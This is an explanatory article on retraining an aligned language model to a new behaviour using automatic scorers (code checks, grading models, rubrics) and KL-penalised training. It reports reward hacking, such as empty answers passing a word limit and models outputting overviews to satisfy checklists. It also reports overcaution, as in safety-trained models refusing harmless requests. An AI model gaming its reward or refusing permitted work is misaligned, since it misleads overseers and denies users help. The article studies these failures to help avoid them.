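# Adapting an aligned language model to a new target behaviour without new human preference annotations

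## What is the task, and what replaces the human annotator?

A language model that serves as an assistant has usually been trained in two stages. It first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Its developer then tunes it on human judgements about which responses are better, so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. Later, the developer may want to change one behaviour, for example to get shorter answers, a required format or a new policy on refusals. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives two cases from existing products: reasoning models whose thinking is needlessly long and expensive, and chat models that have become overly sycophantic.

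The developer could hire people to compare responses again under new instructions. Alternatively, the developer could score the responses using a program, a written rule or another language model, then train the model on those scores while keeping it close to the original.

### From language model to aligned model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats until the response ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Changing its behaviour means moving probability from some responses to others.

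Preference tuning adjusts that probability according to human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them token by token, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors also ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number predicting how much the contractors would like the response. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses scored higher.

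Developers call the tuned model aligned because pretraining teaches it to predict the next token of a web page, not to follow a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and those labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. An aligned model here is a language model already tuned on human preferences, whether or not those preferences are good.

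### The task, with an example

The adaptation begins with two copies of the aligned model. The developer freezes one, the reference model, and trains the other, the policy (the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions, which here are responses). The policy answers a batch of prompts, a scorer that replaces the human annotators assigns each response a number, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable.

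The target behaviour for a hypothetical assistant is a complete and accurate answer of at most 100 words. The scorer is a few lines of code that count the words and return 1 for a response within the limit and 0 for a longer one. Before training, the assistant's pass rate is 20%.

Automatic scoring suits this case because a programmer can state a word limit exactly. Human comparisons came into use for the opposite situation. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted them for tasks where a programmed reward is a poor proxy for the real goal, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise traces the method to problems that are hard to specify. But the word count captures only part of the target behaviour. "Complete and accurate" is as hard to program as it ever was, and the gap leaves room for several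 failures:

- An empty response has zero words and passes.
- A response can meet the limit by dropping the fact the user needed, such as the maximum dose of a medicine.
- A one-line refusal passes where a careful answer of 150 words fails, so training may push the assistant to decline requests that it used to answer.

A user may also ask for a full contract clause and get only 90 words of it. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) examines this kind of spillover, in which a model learns a behaviour that is right in one context and applies it in another where it is wrong.

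### The objective

A scorer that measures only length leaves everything else about the response unprotected. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training then seeks the policy that maximises the expected score minus a multiple of that distance:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

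Here $x$ is a prompt from the training collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is a response from the policy $\pi_\theta$, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$. The score is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's distribution is from that of the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalises that distance. Lambert explains that a larger β keeps the model nearer its starting point, while a smaller one lets training move it further to raise the score.

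The divergence is the average log ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, taken over responses that the policy produces. It uses the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model rarely gives.

The 100-word assistant gives a case small enough to work by hand, if one sorts all responses into two outcomes, within the limit and over it. The reference model puts probability 0.2 on the first outcome and 0.8 on the second. Suppose training takes the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. Then

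$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}\approx 1.354-0.208=1.146\ \text{nats}.$$

Swapping the two distributions gives 1.363 nats instead, so the order matters. The objective above averages over the policy's own responses.

The table below gives the full objective for two values of β, assuming that the policy changes only how often it answers within the limit and keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among the short answers and among the long ones.

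| Policy's pass rate | KL divergence (nats) | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (untrained) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 50% | 0.223 | 0.478 | 0.388 |
| 90% | 1.146 | 0.785 | 0.327 |
| 100% | 1.609 | 0.839 | 0.195 |

At β = 0.1, full compliance is the best of the four policies. At β = 0.5, complying 50% of the time is better than complying 90% of the time, and full compliance has a slightly lower objective than the untrained model. The penalty also separates good short answers from worthless ones, which the scorer cannot do. If the reference model gives an empty response once in 10,000 samples, a policy that always gave one would have a KL divergence of about 9.2 nats from it. At β = 0.1, that policy's objective would be 0.08, below that of the untrained model.

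Preference tuning has used this construction as standard from early on. Ziegler and colleagues, who credit the idea to Jaques and others, trained GPT-2 with it by subtracting β times the log-ratio from the score of each response. In their style experiments, they asked labellers to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In the 100-word assistant, too, the score covers only the target behaviour, and the penalty has to preserve the quality of the text. Ziegler and colleagues' reference model had no preference tuning. Ouyang and colleagues penalised drift from their supervised fine-tuned model at each token to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model. When the reference is an aligned model, staying close to it is meant to preserve the alignment from its earlier preference tuning as well as its fluency.

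### Why developers avoid new annotation

The simplest reason to avoid new human annotations is their cost. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human to label one example and gives $0.001 to $0.01 for a language model. At these rates, labelling each of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts once would cost $16,500 to $33,000 with people and $33 to $330 with a model. The human figure is probably too low, since ranking up to nine responses takes longer than labelling one. A large developer could still afford this once, but the expense matters more when every revision of a policy requires new labels.

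Delay may matter more than price. In the experiments where Ziegler and colleagues gathered labels during training, the run paused whenever the labellers fell behind. New instructions can also contain mistakes, and fixing them often requires relabelling or new data. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report an OpenAI experiment on requests about self-harm in which some annotators favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help people in other regions. *The Realignment Problem*, a paper on models whose alignment no longer matches current policy, adds that annotators' interpretation of revised guidelines drifts and that their labels become less consistent at scale.

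Labels also go out of date when the developer's goals or the model change. Mu and colleagues note that safety data can become outdated as guidelines evolve. *StalePO* (2026) describes the effect of a changed model in machine translation, where an agency serving millions of segments a month cannot pay for new human corrections each time it replaces the underlying system. Its existing corrections were made to an older system's output. They are typically worse than the current model's translations on most dimensions of quality and better on only a few, so a model that learned to imitate them would get worse on the rest.

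*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, attributes the difficulty of changing an aligned model's behaviour to the conventional pipeline, which is designed for a single alignment pass over a fixed set of preferences, so any later correction means rerunning all of it.

### What "without new human preference annotations" means

"Without new human preference annotations" means that nobody compares or ranks responses to produce training data for this adaptation. People still do much of the work. If the target behaviour is a 100-word limit, for example, someone has to choose that limit and decide whether a list of references counts towards it. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and produced two documents, one defining unsafe requests and the other prescribing how the model should respond to them. The researchers then turned these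 policies into rules for a grading model and labelled 518 responses by hand to tune its prompts. Those labels are new human annotations, but they record whether a statement such as "the response contains a short apology" is true, not which response someone prefers.

Older human judgements also remain in the system. The aligned model reflects the judgements of its first labellers, and the penalty brings them into the training objective. Mu and colleagues added their rule-based score to a reward model that had learned helpfulness from human comparisons. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the reward model in the first system to use AI feedback learned harmlessness from a language model's labels but helpfulness from human ones.

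Unlike a word counter, a grading model inherits human preferences, since developers tune most such models on them too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes replacing the probability that a person prefers one response to another with the probability that an AI judge does. Any bias in the judge then passes into the objective. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, reviews evidence that language-model judges favour longer responses, so a judge checking the quality of 100-word answers may work against the word limit. For reasons like these, many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor.

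### Adoption and retention

A rising pass rate does not establish adoption or retention. Adoption is how far the adapted model shows the target behaviour as the developer intended it. Empty answers raise the pass rate without increasing adoption. Retention is how much of the model's earlier capability and alignment survives. It cannot mean keeping all earlier behaviour, because the adaptation is meant to remove long answers.

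General capability and existing alignment need separate tests, because a model can keep one and lose the other. The 100-word assistant might solve mathematics problems as well as before but refuse twice as many harmless requests. People who judge the responses can also miss losses of capability. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred their tuned models even though performance fell on public tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this loss an alignment tax and removed most of it by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

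*Thomson* (2026) reports all three quantities for models retrained to answer differently on contested geopolitical topics. The adapted models gained roughly 75 points on a 100-point scale of the new behaviour, graded by a panel of five language models. General capability stayed within a point of its starting value, and refusals of unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percentage points. The comparison methods also learned the new behaviour, though less of it, and lost refusals in the process, which a score for the new behaviour alone would not have shown. These results come from the method's own developers, and the score for the new behaviour depends on automatic judges.

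## How is a new behaviour turned into an automatic score?

A few lines of code can check whether a response stays within a word limit. To score whether a response is complete or a refusal is tactful, someone has to write down the criteria, and a language model has to judge each response against them. Language models can score far more behaviours than code can, but they cost more to run and make more mistakes.

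### Programs

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check, including word limits, required keywords, JSON output and a ban on commas. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with one or more of these instructions. Models soon did well on it, so Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote 58 less familiar constraints for a second benchmark, IFBench, and another 29 for training. They drew on users' ideas as well as their own and kept the constraints that a Python function could easily check.

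The functions below are simplified checks for two constraints, IFEval's maximum of N words and IFBench's requirement that a keyword appear in a particular sentence. Each function returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

```python
import re

def at_most_n_words(response, n):
    return int(len(response.split()) <= n)

def keyword_in_sentence(response, keyword, k):
    sentences = re.split(r"(?<=[.!?])\s+", response.strip())
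    return int(len(sentences) >= k
               and keyword.lower() in sentences[k - 1].lower())
```

Such checks take almost no compute per response and always return the same result for the same text, but they still make mistakes. The first function counts words by the spaces between them, so a long paragraph of Chinese, which has no spaces, counts as one word. The second treats the full stop in "Dr. Osei" as the end of a sentence, and it finds the keyword "art" inside "party".

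Zhou and colleagues give the example of an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold has followed the instruction, but a strict text comparison fails it because of the extra asterisks. They therefore also compute a loose score, which tests eight versions of the response, with and without its bold markers, first line and last line, and accepts it if any version passes. However, the loose score can accept responses that break the instruction. For example, a 110-word answer would pass a 100-word limit if its last line had 15 words. GPT-4 satisfied 76.9% of the prompts on the strict check and 79.3% on the loose one, so the choice changed the result for about one prompt in 40. The strict check is safer for training on a word limit.

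A developer measures a program's error rate by running it on responses that a person has already checked, and can usually trace each mistake to a line of code.

When a prompt carries several constraints, the developer has to turn several results into one reward. Pyatkin and colleagues use a weighted sum:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,m_i\,w_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the result of check $i$, and the multiplier $m_i$ and weight $w_i$ set how much that check counts. With every multiplier at 1 and every weight at $1/n$, the reward is the average of the checks. Suppose the 100-word assistant must also include a title and avoid commas. A 150-word response with a title and no commas passes two of the three checks and gets a reward of 0.67. Multiplying the three results instead would give it 0.

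Averaging gives partial credit, which is useful when few responses pass everything. But this response earns two thirds of the reward without the behaviour the developer cared about most. Giving the word limit a larger weight reduces the problem.

A program can check counts, positions, formats and fixed strings. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints in real requests are hard to check this way, and that their own can seem contrived. One of their constraints requires every word in the response to have a prime number of letters. A program can confirm that an answer gives the correct maximum dose of a medicine only if the developer supplies that dose.

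### Grading models with written rules

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards (2024) show how a grading model can score behaviour that code cannot. Mu and colleagues observed that language models answer narrow questions, such as whether a response contains an apology, more accurately than broad ones, such as whether it follows a long policy. They therefore split their policy on unsafe requests into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user's request" and "provides a complete and accurate response". The policy determines which propositions should be true. A refusal of a request for criminal advice should contain a short apology and no criticism, while a response to a harmless request should not be a refusal.

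A grading model reads the prompt and the response and answers yes or no to each proposition. The scorer records the probability of "yes", so a doubtful case might contribute 0.6. The grading model judges each response on 13 to 18 propositions, depending on the type of request. The scorer also combines the answers into probabilities for five overall classes, which range from ideal to disallowed.

The scorer adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from the existing helpfulness reward model:

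$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

In this equation $p$ is the prompt, $c$ is the response, $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score, and each $\phi_i$ is one of the probabilities. To set the weights $w_i$, Mu and colleagues needed responses in a known order of quality. They had a language model write four for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the assistant should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the disallowed content. The policy itself supplies the order, so nobody has to rank them. The fitting procedure then adjusts the weights to minimise this loss, averaged over pairs of a better and a worse response:

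$$\max\left(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse})-R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\right)$$

The loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. There are so few weights that a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes.

The method accepts any number as a feature, including the result of a word count, so the 100-word assistant can illustrate the arithmetic. The scores below are invented. The weights are 2 for the word count and 1 for the grader's probability that the answer is complete.

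| Response | Reward model | Word check | Probability of "complete" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 90 words | 1.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 4.40 |
| Complete, 180 words | 2.0 | 0 | 0.95 | 2.95 |
| Empty | −1.0 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The reward model alone scores the 180-word answer above the 90-word one, which gives that pair a loss of 1.5. With the weights applied, the 90-word answer scores 1.45 higher than the 180-word one, the loss falls to zero, and the empty answer ranks last.

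In a human evaluation, the model trained with Rule Based Rewards reached an F1 score of 97.1, against 91.7 for a model trained on human safety comparisons. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of responses without disallowed content and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. The rule-based model scored 97.3% and 97.0% on these, and the human-feedback model scored 100% and 84.7%, so the whole advantage comes from fewer unnecessary refusals. A third model, trained only to be helpful, also had a higher F1 than the human-feedback model, at 95.8, although 6.4% of its responses were unsafe. A developer who worries more about disallowed content than about refusals would rank the three models differently.

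The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety data refused every harmless request in their test, because the comparisons contained too few refusals that annotators had ranked low. The researchers added such examples by hand before training the model used as the baseline. Their evaluation was fairly small, with 283 harmless requests and 70 that called for refusal. Members of the research team judged the responses without seeing which model had written them.

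For the human-feedback baseline, annotators rated four responses to each of several thousand prompts, far more than the 518 responses that the researchers labelled for the rules. When the researchers cut the baseline's data to 518 responses, the model did slightly worse on safety and unnecessary refusals than both the full baseline and the model trained with the rules.

The 518 labels also show how often the grading models err. The largest model agreed with the labels 93.6% of the time, and the three smaller ones agreed 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8% of the time. Mu and colleagues tuned their grading prompts by hand against the same labels, so accuracy on new responses may be lower. They expect more difficulty on subjective tasks such as judging an essay, where explicit rules are hard to write.

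OpenAI has since changed what it scores. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method it used for GPT-5. They object that scoring refusals teaches the model to react to how a request sounds. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full instructions for igniting a firework compound when a user phrased the question as a technical calculation, but flatly refused a blunter request for the same information.

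The newer scorer ignores whether the model refused. One grade, $s$, measures how well the response complies with the safety policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another, $h$, measures helpfulness on the same scale and gives credit for safe alternatives as well as direct answers. The reward is their product:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

A response that gives full instructions for a dangerous request might have $h=1$ and $s=0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with $h=0.1$ and $s=1$ gets 0.1, and a general overview with safer alternatives might get 0.6. Multiplying the components ensures that a severe violation always gets 0, whereas adding them, as Rule Based Rewards do, can let a high helpfulness score outweigh a violation unless the weights prevent it. The reward for the 100-word assistant could likewise multiply the word check by a grade for completeness, so that both the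 empty answer and the 180-word answer would get close to 0.

To check their automatic results, Yuan and colleagues showed human reviewers pairs of responses to 2,000 real prompts, without showing them the policy. In a controlled comparison, reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for a refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. These results support the method as a whole, but they don't measure how often the scorer misjudges a single response.

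### Code for what can be counted, a model for the rest

Many instructions mix constraints that code can check with others that need judgement. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check hard constraints on length, format and keywords, and a language model, QwQ-32B, to check soft ones such as style and content. The code and the model each give a score of 1 only if the response meets all the constraints they check, and the reward is the average of the two scores, so it can be 0, 0.5 or 1.

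Before training, Peng and colleagues tested this split between code and a language model on pairs of responses where one followed the instruction better. Their test set is also called IFBench but is unrelated to Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark. The combination picked the better response 58.1% of the time, against 48.6% for code alone and 37.4% for the language model alone. On pairs that differed only in hard constraints, code scored 60.6% and the model 31.5%, a gap that Peng and colleagues attribute partly to language models' weakness at counting. These scores are low, three of them below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because a pass-or-fail scorer often gives both responses the same result and so cannot choose between them.

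The training set has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. To keep the instructions realistic, a language model wrote the constraints by describing ones that existing responses already met. Another model wrote the checking code, and the researchers found almost no errors when they read it. About 78% of the constraints were soft.

They then trained a model that had had supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning, using different parts of the scorer. Multi-IF tests multi-turn conversations in several languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraint types.

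| Scorer used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard, model for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Model for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Model for soft only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

Training with code as the only scorer lowered the CFBench score below its starting point, which matters to any developer thinking of scoring only the part of a behaviour that code can count. Training with the language model as the only scorer came within three points of the full method on all three benchmarks, even though the model was right on fewer than a third of the hard-constraint pairs in the earlier test. A scorer's accuracy on a test set is evidently only a rough guide to how useful it will be in training.

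Scoring responses with the language model took up about 80% of the time for each training step. On eight H800 GPUs, a batch of 512 responses took about 180 seconds, or roughly 2.8 GPU-seconds per response. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a smaller grader on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's judgements. It runs on one GPU and takes about 0.23 GPU-seconds per response, but the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 when QwQ-32B did the grading.

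Averaging the two halves lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. A 180-word answer that meets every soft constraint earns 0.5, the same as a 90-word answer that meets none. Pyatkin and colleagues tried a rule that gives priority to the check. A response that fails the check keeps its score of 0, while one that passes gains 1 point if an existing reward model rates it above a threshold and loses 0.5 otherwise. If the only check is a word limit, a good short answer would earn 2, a poor short answer 0.5 and any long answer 0.

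### Checklists and rubrics

The methods above apply one set of rules to a whole category of prompts. A developer can also have a language model write separate criteria for each prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) does this for 130,000 instructions from real conversations. For each instruction, small models first write responses of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then lists the ways they could fail, turns each into a yes-or-no question and rates its importance from 0 to 100. The same model grades each response on each question 25 times, and the results are averaged. If a program can check a question exactly, the program's result makes up half of the score for that question.

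The researchers used the weighted scores to pick a better and a worse response to each prompt. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Its score on InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions, rose from 78.1 to 84.1. Training on the same large model's grades without a checklist lowered the score to 76.1, so the gain came from the written questions. The advantage over purpose-built reward models was less clear. Training with one of them gave 83.5 on InFoBench, and training with another gave a much better result on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, although both lowered the IFEval score.

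With early versions of the checklist, some models learned to produce a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added a question to every checklist: does the response address the request directly?

A rubric is a similar list in which criteria carry points and may describe faults as well as merits. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a single automatic check is just a rubric with one criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard formula. The response earns the points for each merit it has and each fault it avoids, divided by the total available:

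$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The grader sets $g_k$ to 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and to 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for a fault. Suppose a user asks the 100-word assistant for the maximum dose of a medicine. The rubric gives 5 points for staying within the limit, 4 for stating the dose and −3 for making a false claim. A correct 90-word answer earns 12 points out of 12, and a correct 150-word answer earns 7, or 0.58. An empty answer gets 5 points for staying within the limit and 3 for making no false claim, so it earns 8, or 0.67, which is more than the correct long answer. Raising the dose criterion to 6 points puts the long answer ahead. Such problems are not flagged by the formula, so it is worth scoring a few deliberately bad answers before training.

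Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, note that summed points also hide information, because responses with quite different strengths can receive the same total. They borrow a model from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers and accounts for how sharply each question separates strong students from weak ones. They replaced the exam questions with rubric criteria, and the language model they trained this way scored 1.7 points higher than one trained with a standard method, a small gain on a measure that is itself an average over rubric criteria.

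Rubrics can express almost anything that a person can put in a sentence, including the quality of an argument or the safety of an AI agent's actions. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with exact checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone. Rubrics usually require more grading, because the number of requests to the grader grows with the number of criteria. A ten-item checklist with 25 samples per item takes 250 judgements per response. Peng and colleagues put all soft constraints into one request, which reduces the number of requests but makes the grader's task harder. When they replaced their grader, QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before it answers, with a larger model that does not, the trained model's IFEval score fell from 84.5 to 76.9.

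A rubric written by a language model can be wrong even if the grader applies it perfectly. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on agent safety, compares GPT-5.1's rubrics with human-revised versions on 200 training examples. The scores differed by 0.115 on average, by a weighted measure. Five rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote for the same material differed from one another by a similar amount, 0.120. The human-revised versions were generally stricter, which suggests that generated rubrics tend to be too lenient.

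### How often graders are wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the errors of five graders, criterion by criterion, on responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared each grader's verdicts with the majority vote of a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). A false pass is a criterion that the grader judged to be met and the panel judged to be unmet, and a false fail is the opposite.

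| Grader | Medical: agreement | Medical: false passes | Medical: false fails | Science: false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% |

These percentages are shares of all judgements, since the three medical columns add up to about 100. If responses miss half of the criteria, GPT-5's 4.4% means it wrongly passed 8.8% of the missed criteria. Some of the recorded errors may be the panel's own, since it agrees with human graders only about as well as they agree with one another.

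In about 53,000 cases where a grader wrongly gave credit during training, the most common reason (33%) was that a criterion had two requirements and the response met only one. In another 21%, the response was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. A developer can avoid many errors of the first kind by giving each criterion a single requirement.

*MetaRubric* (2026) looks for grading errors without reference labels by removing the evidence a criterion requires and testing whether the response still gets credit. For the medicine question, it would delete the sentence with the dose and grade the answer again. If the answer still passes the dose criterion, the grader was not relying on the dose.

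A low error rate can still ruin the reward when the target behaviour is rare. Suppose the prompts are hard, and only 1% of the assistant's responses are complete, accurate and within 100 words. The grader recognises every one of these but also passes 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 responses:

- 100 truly comply, and the grader passes all 100.
- 9,900 do not comply, and the grader passes 5% of them, which is 495.

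The grader rewards 595 responses, and 495 of them (83%) are wrong, even though its overall accuracy is about 95%. The next table gives the share of wrong responses among those rewarded for other starting points, again with a grader that never misses a good response.

| Responses that truly comply | Wrong, at 5% false passes | Wrong, at 1% false passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 50% |
| 20% | 17% | 4% |
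| 50% | 5% | 1% |

The problem is worst at the beginning, when the model rarely shows the new behaviour. Running an exact check before the grader helps. The untrained assistant stays within 100 words 20% of the time, so a word counter would send only 2,000 of the 10,000 responses to the grader, including all 100 good ones. If the grader's error rate is the same on short responses, it wrongly accepts 95 of the remaining 1,900, or 5%. The share of rewards given to bad responses falls from 83% to 49%, and the grader scores 80% fewer responses.

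A second grader would help even more if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Only 0.25% of the bad responses would then get past both graders, and about 20% of the rewards would be wrong. Such independence is doubtful, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak and a strong grader made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Asking one grader the same question repeatedly averages out random variation but not any consistent misreading.

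Because overall accuracy is so uninformative here, the developer should also read a random sample of the responses that passed. A sample of 100 is enough to estimate the share that should have failed to within about 10 percentage points.

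## How does the score change the model?

The four methods below use scores to adjust the policy's weights, the internal numbers that determine its probabilities. They differ in where the training text comes from and in how the score affects the direction and size of each adjustment.

### Filtered self-training

The simplest method is to throw away every response that fails and train the model to reproduce the rest. Researchers also call it rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For the 100-word assistant, it works like this:

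1. Collect 1,000 prompts and sample ten responses to each from the aligned model.
2. Run the word counter on all 10,000 responses. At a pass rate of 20%, about 2,000 pass.
3. Delete the failures and any exact duplicates.
4. Run SFT on what remains.
5. Measure the pass rate on prompts that were not in the training set.

Step 4 minimises the standard SFT loss, which Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write as

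$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|}\log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t}\right)$$

Here $y^*$ is a response that passed, $y^*_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y^*_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.05 adds 3.0, so training concentrates on the tokens to which the model gives low probability.

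With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the policy would match the aligned model's own distribution over short answers, with a pass rate of 100% and a KL divergence of 1.61 nats from the reference model. Real training falls short of this because the model has to generalise from a limited sample. Training also doesn't use the 8,000 failures, so long answers become less probable only because short ones become more probable.

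Filtering also changes the mix of prompts. A question about a capital city might yield ten short answers and a question about tax law none, so the training set fills up with easy questions. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, measured this by sampling 192 responses to each of 100 arithmetic puzzles about sets of integers. The 34 hard puzzles supplied only 595 of the 7,961 responses that passed the filter, or 7%. Capping the number of responses per prompt would even out the mix, but it can't help with prompts where no response passed.

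### DPO on pairs labelled by the scorer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from failures too, by contrasting them with successes. Developers usually take its pairs from human comparisons, but a scorer can label them just as well:

1. Sample eight responses to each prompt from the aligned model. Suppose that two pass and six fail.
2. Pair a passing response with a failing one. Two passes and six failures allow 12 different pairs, and the developer keeps one or more of them.
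3. Compute the probability of each response in the pair under the policy and under the reference model.
4. Update the policy so that the passing response gains probability relative to the failing one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over the whole collection of pairs.

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, set out the quantities involved. DPO gives each response an internal score, which is β times its log-ratio:

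$$s(y)=\beta\left[\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The difference between the two scores sets the probability that the passing response $y_w$ ranks above the failing response $y_l$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\right)}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln p$$

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both scores are 0, $p$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the passing response by 2 nats and lowers that of the failing one by 3. The log-ratios now differ by 5 nats. With β at 0.1, the scores differ by 0.5, which gives a preference probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. If the log-ratios differ by 20 nats, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The strength of each update is proportional to $1-p$, so it shrinks as the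 passing response's score rises relative to the failing one's.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss, 0.47, as +2 and −3, even though in the first case both responses have become less probable. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which may or may not be short. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee a rising pass rate, so a developer has to sample from the trained model and count how many responses pass.

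### GRPO

Filtered self-training and DPO can both work from a fixed collection of responses. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is a reinforcement learning method that samples new ones at every step:

1. Sample eight responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with the word counter.
3. Convert each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than the rest of its group.
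4. Raise the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage, and lower it for those with a negative one.
5. Discard the responses and start again with the updated policy, for hundreds or thousands of steps.

The advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$, as *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) defines it, is

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

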